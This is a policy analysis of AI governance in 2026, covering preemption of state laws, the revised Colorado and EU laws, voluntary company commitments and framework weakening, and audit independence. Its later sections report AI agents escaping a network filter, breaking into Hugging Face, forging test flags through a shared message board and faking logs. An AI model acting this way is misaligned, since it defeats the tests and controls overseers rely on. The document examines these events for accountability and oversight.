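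No court had ruled on the question by the end of November 2026, but the pressure may have worked in at least two states. Colorado rewrote its act while the Justice Department's challenge was pending. In Utah, a Republican legislator named Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with public safety plans and a fifteen-day deadline for incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A threat can work even if its legal theory is invalid, because a state that backs down early avoids a lawsuit and may keep a grant.

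Other states ignored the threat. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in July 2026. Connecticut's governor had helped to stop an AI bill in 2024 by threatening to veto it. In 2026 he signed a broad AI bill that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto.

Some members of Congress from both parties looked for a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and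 Illinois laws.

This bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that replaces the bar with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork of state laws. It probably would for any company that operates in a state with stricter laws, though companies elsewhere would face new duties.

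The two sides restated their positions at a conference on 1 December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules burden small companies most and may drive some services out of a state. Fiefia objected to even a temporary freeze, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is strong if the federal law is weak, because states would be unable to respond as the danger changed, but it is weaker if the federal law is as strict as the best state laws. EPIC's director told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

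As of early December, no federal statute overrides state AI laws, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* considers such a statute far less likely than before the election. The new Congress can refuse to freeze state laws, but Trump can veto federal minimum standards, and the Democrats lack the votes to override him. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that the executive order and the litigation task force remain in place after the election, and that the outgoing Congress could still attach pre-emption to a bill it has to pass before January. A state that passes a strict law in 2027 should therefore still expect to defend it in court.

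### Telling repair from hollowing out

Almost everyone who weakens a law says that they are repairing it, and sometimes they are right. Four questions help to separate a repair from a hollowing out:

1. Do the remaining duties still address the harm for which the legislature passed the law?
2. Can a regulator or an affected person check whether a company has met those duties?
3. Who asked for the change?
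4. Did the legislature add any powers or duties, and do they concern the same harm?

The first two matter most. Who asked for a change is weaker evidence, because the companies that would save money from it are often also the first to find out that a rule doesn't work. It is stronger evidence when their public reasons don't fit the changes they got.

**Colorado.** The sponsors argue that the 2026 act repairs the earlier law. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, they say that people refused a job or a home by a machine deserve to know what criteria it used and to have a chance to correct mistakes. The new act gives them both and, where commercially reasonable, review by a person who is trained for the task, has authority to change the decision and doesn't simply defer to the machine.

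Most of these duties are easier to check than the old ones. A rejected applicant knows whether she received a letter, but only an expert with access to the system could judge whether its developer had taken reasonable care. The act also requires companies to keep records for three years. A modest law that takes effect may also protect people better than a strict one that a court has suspended.

One can argue that the 2026 act hollowed out the earlier law because it doesn't require impact assessments. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of equally qualified women. Each rejected woman can receive a truthful explanation, and have all her personal data correct, without learning that the tool favours men, because the bias is visible only when somebody compares the two groups. Impact assessments were the means of making that comparison. EPIC similarly complains that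 the new act removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

Ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers and to the developers of their tools, and the 2026 act bars both from using contracts to make others pay for discrimination they commit. This addition is useful and concerns the original harm. But a victim has to suspect discrimination before she can sue, and a company with no duty to test may not know it is discriminating.

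Enforcement also looks weak. A violation can cost up to $20,000, so if every applicant who gets no explanation counts separately, 1,000 of them could cost an employer $20 million. But a company that breaks the law unknowingly for the first time can usually avoid paying anything by fixing the problem within sixty days of a warning, so a careless company has little to lose by waiting for a warning. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra post. That is two days a week to cover employment, housing, lending and several other fields, though existing staff can help.

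The attorney general must also report each January, from 2028, on how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has let off with a warning. These figures would be among the best evidence of whether the law works. But the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the sixty-day period, and all of it expires on 1 January 2030. Unless the legislature renews the duty, there will be only two reports. Ending the sixty-day period makes the law stricter, so the loss of the reports may be a drafting accident.

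The evidence on who asked for the change is mixed, since the governor and the original sponsor wanted it, as did businesses. Colorado seems to have repaired the individual's right to an explanation and given up most of the attempt to prevent discrimination. It did so fairly openly, by repealing the old act and writing one that avoids the term "artificial intelligence". A legislature that wanted to deceive voters would more likely have kept the well-known name and removed the duties.

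The case for repair is stronger in the European Union. The high-risk duties remain in the law, and outsiders can verify the reason for postponing them, which is that the standards were late. Some means of checking also survive. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises clients that a company which decides its system isn't high-risk, despite its use in a sensitive area, should still document that assessment so it can show it to regulators, and that registration remains. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on time in August 2026. The omnibus could also help against discrimination, because it lets more companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. They needed that permission, but the omnibus doesn't require them to look for bias.

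The argument that the law has been hollowed out rests on the delay and on changes that late standards don't explain, such as the narrower definition of a safety component and the softer training duty. Job applicants and borrowers must wait sixteen more months for protections that the EU announced in 2024. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that ignored the date lost nothing, and both may remember this when the next deadline approaches.

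The ban on sexual deepfakes is a serious rule meant to protect real victims, but it protects different people from a different harm, so it can't make up for a delay in the rules on hiring or credit. It was also the part of the package that was easiest for voters to understand. The Council said in its statement that the ban sent a clear message, and presented it alongside the relief for business. Edelman would have expected a legislature to pair a visible prohibition with a quiet postponement, but a legislature might also pass both because it thought both were good policy.

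For now the postponement looks more like a repair, though it came with some weakening of the Act. December 2027 will be a better test. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start then even if the standards are unfinished, unless the EU amends the Act again. If the EU postpones the duties again even though the standards are ready, late standards were not the real reason.

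## What companies' voluntary commitments reveal and whether they are kept

While Colorado and the EU were rewriting laws that had not yet taken effect, the main AI companies were already operating under voluntary commitments. These can take effect the day a company announces them, without lawmakers weakening them first, but the company can drop them at any time. They are therefore useful to the public only if they help people tell careful companies from careless ones or make companies more careful than they would otherwise be.

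### When a promise carries information

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how an act can reveal something that outsiders can't observe. An employer can't see how able an applicant is. But if able people find a degree much easier to get than others do, the employer can treat it as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

A company's promise can work in the same way. Suppose that promising to test every model thoroughly before release brings a company a benefit of 10, in arbitrary units, through customers' trust and politicians' goodwill. A careful company already does most of this testing, so keeping the promise costs it 4. A careless company would have to hire staff and delay its products, which would cost it 15. The careful company gains 6 by making the promise and the careless one would lose 5, so only the careful one makes it.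 Economists call an act like this a costly signal when its benefit is greater than its cost to a careful company but less than its cost to a careless one.

If the promise costs nothing, both companies gain 10 by signing, so both sign. An outsider who thought that half of all companies were careful learns nothing from the signatures and will still think that half of the signatories are careful.

A demanding promise can also become uninformative if the reward for signing is too large. If a ceremony with the president raises the benefit from 10 to 20, the careless company gains 5 after its full costs of 15, so it signs too.

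A more serious problem is that the careless company bears the cost of 15 only if it keeps its promise. If it signs and carries on as before, it risks only the damage from exposure. Suppose that damage would be 30 and the chance of exposure is one in ten. The expected cost is then 3, well below the benefit of 10. Exposure would have to be more likely than one in three to stop this company from signing. Strict wording therefore doesn't make a promise costly to sign if nobody can check whether the company keeps it.

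A promise may change what companies do even if it reveals nothing about them. Employees can hold managers to it, and companies that want to be careful but fear losing ground to competitors may find caution easier if everyone promises together. But evidence for such effects has to come from what companies do after they sign.

### The promises of 2023, 2024 and 2026

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on their models, research risks to society and work on problems such as climate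 change. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented these as immediate steps while the administration worked on regulation.

The promises were easy to make. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in July 2023 that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The scope was also narrow, as Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on release, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a company could sign without changing the products it was already selling.

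In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, and the Seoul signatories differed on this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve of the eighteen companies that had promised a framework had published one, and six had not, including Mistral and Inflection. Some of the eighteen had joined after the summit. Failing to publish is more informative than publishing, because the company decides what its framework says.

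On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which asks each company for four things:

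1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal team and the outside evaluators.

The signatories also agree to meet to set standards and accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

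These signatures reveal very little. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has experts grade AI companies twice a year. Nearly three months before the signing, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI a failing grade. Both companies signed the accord, so a signature doesn't help an outsider tell a careful company from a careless one. A refusal would have been more informative, because signing brought a ceremony with the president and perhaps a lower chance of binding rules.

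Keeping the accord could require much more of its signatories. When Stelling and colleagues graded safety frameworks, none of the six signatories scored above 25 per cent for internal audits of AI risk, and only OpenAI did for having a board committee responsible for that risk. Several signatories would therefore have to set up audits or committees that they hadn't promised in their frameworks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. That confidence would be better founded once each company had named its auditor and its committee.

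### What companies disclose

Wang and colleagues tested companies against the 2023 commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments' wording. Two researchers separately scored all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

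The companies did best on commitments that served their commercial interests or required nothing of them. All sixteen had reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. At least ten companies scored nothing on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, depending on whether Palantir gets no marks or full marks.

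Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better, not because they took their promises more seriously. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether signing changed anything.

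Two later reviews looked beyond the White House commitments. In one, Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. The criteria were deliberately demanding, but a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

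The most recent review is the Future of Life Institute's, from July 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven experts graded nine companies in six categories, including safety frameworks, using public information and a survey of the companies. No company received an A in any category.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall practice, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
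|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth of nine |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

These studies mostly score what companies disclose, and companies may do more or less than that. A company that protects its model weights well may have good reason not to publish the details, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they would then give it no marks. Missing survey answers also affected the 2026 grades, since xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't respond. Mistral said the criteria didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

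A company can also get credit for a promise it breaks. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. In Wang and colleagues' study, Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs.

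### Promises under pressure

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In a long public explanation, Anthropic argued mainly that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may be no safer.

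Stelling and colleagues point out that the earlier pledge, version 2.2, already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In 2025 Google DeepMind also began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks to justify its release decisions.

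The signalling example shows why companies want these exits. The cost of keeping a promise depends on what competitors do. A promise might cost a careful company 4 if every company keeps it, but 15 if it keeps the promise alone and loses customers to the others. At 15, it has as much reason to withdraw as a careless company. An exit clause lets it benefit from making the promise but avoid the cost of keeping it when competitors don't, which is when the promise would matter most. Because several companies have such clauses, one reckless release could loosen the requirements at all of them.

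Still, an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that the company would break. The public knows in advance when the company expects to relax its commitment, and OpenAI's clause would at least require it to admit doing so. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers take a harsher view, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts".

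To measure how common such changes are, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced each commitment through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document or a non-binding section. This figure excludes 173 newly added commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up about 48 per cent of all changes. This calculation favours the companies, since a new commitment may be trivial, but it shows that the frameworks gained commitments while existing ones weakened.

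Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. On a strict reading, the accounts did not identify 64 per cent of the changes, often because they mentioned only a general theme. They did not identify 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Even Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 contained no hint of 27 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

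Zhu considers this pattern consistent with decoupling, because organisations keeping up appearances would describe what they add and say less about what they loosen. But he doesn't infer intent, since the people who write the announcements may be more interested in the new parts. His numbers are approximate. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did much of the coding under his direction, and no other person checked it independently.

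### The pauses of 2026

Halting work is more plausibly a costly signal than signing a commitment, because it costs money regardless of what the company has promised. Several companies halted work in 2026. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

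On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, as the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

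The companies' promises probably explain little of this restraint. Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after removing its pledge to pause, so it didn't need the pledge in order to stop. Most of the pauses also came after models had broken into other organisations' systems. Even a fairly careless company might have stopped at that point, because it would have had to consider lawsuits, investigators and nervous customers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that ignores its limits is a poor product.

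The evidence for a link between commitments and conduct is stronger at OpenAI. On 7 August, according to Reuters, the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "critical" capability, the highest level in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so it may have influenced which work stopped. But OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in at the time, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each influenced the decision.

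A clearer case would be a company that stopped because of a bad result in a test it had promised to run, before outsiders knew of any problem and while its competitors carried on. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest because internal tests prompted it, but the company had by then been under public scrutiny for two months. Outsiders know about most pauses only from the companies' announcements, and can't tell how much a company lost by pausing or whether some of the work would have been late anyway.

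### Lessons from older industries

There are few AI companies and little data on their conduct, so it helps to look at industries where researchers could measure whether promises changed anything. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later created Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In the programme's early years, the association had no outside inspectors and did not expel members that ignored the codes.

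Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could compare members with non-members over about a decade, allowing for the size and type of each plant. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

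Membership in the codes was the reverse of a costly signal. The worst polluters had the most to gain from a better reputation, and joining demanded little of them because nobody enforced the codes. Someone who took membership as a sign of a clean company would have judged companies less accurately than someone who ignored it.

In two 2013 studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that the programme's members polluted more than comparable non-members, but that membership substantially reduced accidents. This is probably because an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. AI companies similarly have their own reasons to protect model weights, which are valuable property, but less reason to spend money on preventing harm to strangers.

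In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. They followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised the EPA to look for their own violations and correct them. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through.

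If the same holds for AI, promises work best when a regulator also inspects companies, and the companies that most need to improve are the least likely to keep them. Short and Toffel's finding about threats suggests that promises made to avoid a penalty may change companies' behavior less than promises made willingly. The comparison is imperfect because the EPA had inspectors, emission limits and decades of experience, while no authority had comparable powers over frontier models when AI companies made their promises in 2023 and 2024.

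### When promises become duties

SB 53 gives companies' promises legal force. A large developer that ignores its published framework now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation as well as embarrassment, which addresses the main weakness of the earlier commitments. But the developer still writes the framework and decides what to do about each subject the law requires it to cover, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities.

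This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises "we will run four named tests before every release" and runs only three has broken its promise. If it promises only "we will test our models as appropriate", it can argue that three were enough. Even a careful company has a legal reason to prefer the vague wording, because it can't be sure that it will never miss a test. OpenAI defended itself against the first public complaint under SB 53 partly by calling its own framework ambiguous.

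Suppose a company's framework contains 40 precise promises, and the company has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each one in a given year. It should expect two violations a year, with fines of up to $2 million. If it makes 30 of the promises too vague to break, it should expect an average of half a violation a year, with fines of up to $500,000. This would save it at most $1.5 million a year, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The low maximum fine therefore gives the company little reason either to make its promises vague or to keep them.

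A maximum fine of $100 million would strengthen both incentives. The same rewriting would then save up to $150 million a year. If a legislature raises the penalty without setting minimum contents for the frameworks, companies may comply better but also put less in them.

Vague wording also has disadvantages for companies. Reviewers such as Stelling and colleagues give lower marks for phrases like "may consider", and customers or employees may notice. The EU's Code of Practice sets criteria for the frameworks of companies that sign it, so signatories that sell in Europe can't leave all their commitments vague, though they can give the Commission more detail than they publish.

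Frameworks were becoming vaguer before SB 53 took effect. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it would have outside testers examine its safeguards, but by August it had removed that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in much of the document. In September Google DeepMind changed a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new one refers only to "historical rates", which makes it much harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

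SB 53 did not yet apply, so it can't be the whole explanation, although companies may have expected such laws. Zhu's data don't show that the pattern got worse afterwards either. Weakenings made up 78 per cent of changes to existing commitments before January 2026 and 72 per cent after it. The comparison covers only twelve revisions, so it is weak evidence either way.

A developer can also change a commitment before breaking it. SB 53 allows this as long as the developer publishes the new framework within thirty days, with a justification for any material modification. The justification must explain why the framework changed, but it doesn't have to list every changed commitment. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, showing whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information with little effort. Anthropic has published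 one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0.

Even the existing duty to justify revisions may not be working. Zhu found no published explanation for any of xAI's revisions, including one in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, that weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments. The law doesn't define "material modification", so the lack of an explanation doesn't prove a violation. But if 24 such changes don't count as material, the duty requires very little.

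## Compliance programmes and audits: when they change conduct

Laws often leave gaps, such as SB 53's undefined term "material modification", that regulated organisations have to fill. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how organisations do this, mainly in American employment law.

### How a vague duty becomes a compliance programme

Her account has four steps:

1. **A legislature passes an ambiguous law.** The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate, but it didn't define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it.

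2. **Employers create offices and policies to show that they comply.** They appoint an equal opportunity officer, write an anti-harassment policy and set up a procedure for complaints. Outsiders can see these things, and managers can still hire and promote much as they did before.

3. **The same structures spread as good practice.** Personnel managers and lawyers recommend them to one another, until an employer without a complaints procedure looks negligent.

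4. **Courts come to accept the structures as compliance.** A judge can't easily tell why a manager passed somebody over for promotion. She can see that the employer has the procedure every respectable employer has, and she may count it in the employer's favour without asking whether it works.

Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what the law requires, which can happen without anyone planning it. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on her 2016 book, summarises the result as practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little about it.

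In two 1998 cases about sexual harassment by supervisors, the US Supreme Court held that an employer could often defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. This encourages employers to have a procedure, which is presumably good. But a procedure that employees are afraid to use may also protect the employer.

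*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that structures such as anti-discrimination policies become symbols of compliance inside organisations and then influence how judges understand compliance. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined who wins when this happens, using the same representative sample of federal court opinions on employment discrimination from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In a logistic regression that held other recorded factors constant, employers were much more likely to win when the judge accepted the existence of an unexamined policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination.

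This doesn't prove that the judges' deference decided the cases. Employers with a procedure may have discriminated less, or a judge who had already made up her mind may have cited the policy to support her conclusion. The sample also leaves out disputes settled before a judge wrote an opinion. So the research is stronger evidence that judges accept compliance structures uncritically than of how many employees lost for that reason.

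AI safety law seems open to the same process. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and Illinois uses the same phrase. The companies' shared practices therefore help define the legal duty from the start. Judges have had little chance to defer to these practices yet because the laws are new.

### Two kinds of decoupling

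In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described organisations that adopt a formal policy to look legitimate and then don't follow it. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. There is a gap between policy and practice if the release team, short of time, calls a new model a minor update and never runs the test.

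Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organisation can follow its policy faithfully without getting any closer to the policy's goal. An AI company has this problem when it runs a safety test that doesn't measure the danger.

The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in used ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a "flag". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks.

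A count of captured flags could therefore have included forged ones. Even an accurate count would have measured how well single agents hack isolated programs, but the more serious danger turned out to be hundreds of agents working together outside their sandboxes. Anyone auditing with a checklist could still have marked the evaluation as complete, because OpenAI did run it.

An auditor who compares a company's promises with its records should notice if the company never ran a test it promised. It is much harder to notice that a test measures the wrong thing, because the auditor has to know what a good test would look like, and experts disagree about that for many AI risks.

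### The Gujarat experiment

Even an auditor who understands the subject may have reasons not to report problems. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, which requires many polluting plants to have their emissions audited. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, who sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made several changes together:

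- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a second team to some plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The old system had largely failed. Duflo and colleagues compared the auditors' readings for particulate matter (dust and soot) with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59 per cent actually did, so at least 52 per cent of plants received a false pass. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors made up numbers to please their clients.

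Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Duflo and colleagues also found that the plants then polluted less. Pollution fell by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ), which is modest, but the dirtiest plants cut the most. Both groups faced the same legal limits, so the difference came from the way the audits worked.

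This is unusually good evidence because the researchers measured conduct directly and had a control group. But they tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effects of random assignment, the central fee and the repeat measurements on the improvement.

### The investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR for an outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators' 91-page analysis was published the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits that OpenAI gave them to run its models.

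The period OpenAI set excluded earlier misbehaviour during training and the intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed.

OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. The question was reasonable, but it was also the most likely to produce a partial excuse, and the investigators did conclude that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. They didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A regulator would need answers to all three to decide whether the company's models were safe.

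The investigators' access was good in some respects. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and interviewed nine researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. They eventually received about 1,300, including the models' raw reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues revised their report substantially as a result. To check whether the collection was complete, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

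The investigators couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They acknowledge that Sol made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and could have lied without the investigators noticing.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, except for the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could decline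 to invite its authors next time.

METR and Redwood did face pressure like that on Gujarat's auditors, except that they stood to lose access instead of fees. But the report still revealed the scale of the attack and the faked logs. OpenAI's control over the terms seems to have affected which questions went unasked more than what the report disclosed.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants stronger terms for future cases. Outside researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and could run the models involved and analyse their training data.

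### Illinois and California

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the text that became law, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents the developer has published in part. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking.

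The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. The attorney general can use a bad report to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but no penalty is automatic.

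Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes these audits as examining model risks and mitigations, but the engrossed text calls only for an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Such an audit should catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but it could easily pass one that ran a useless test on schedule and described it accurately.

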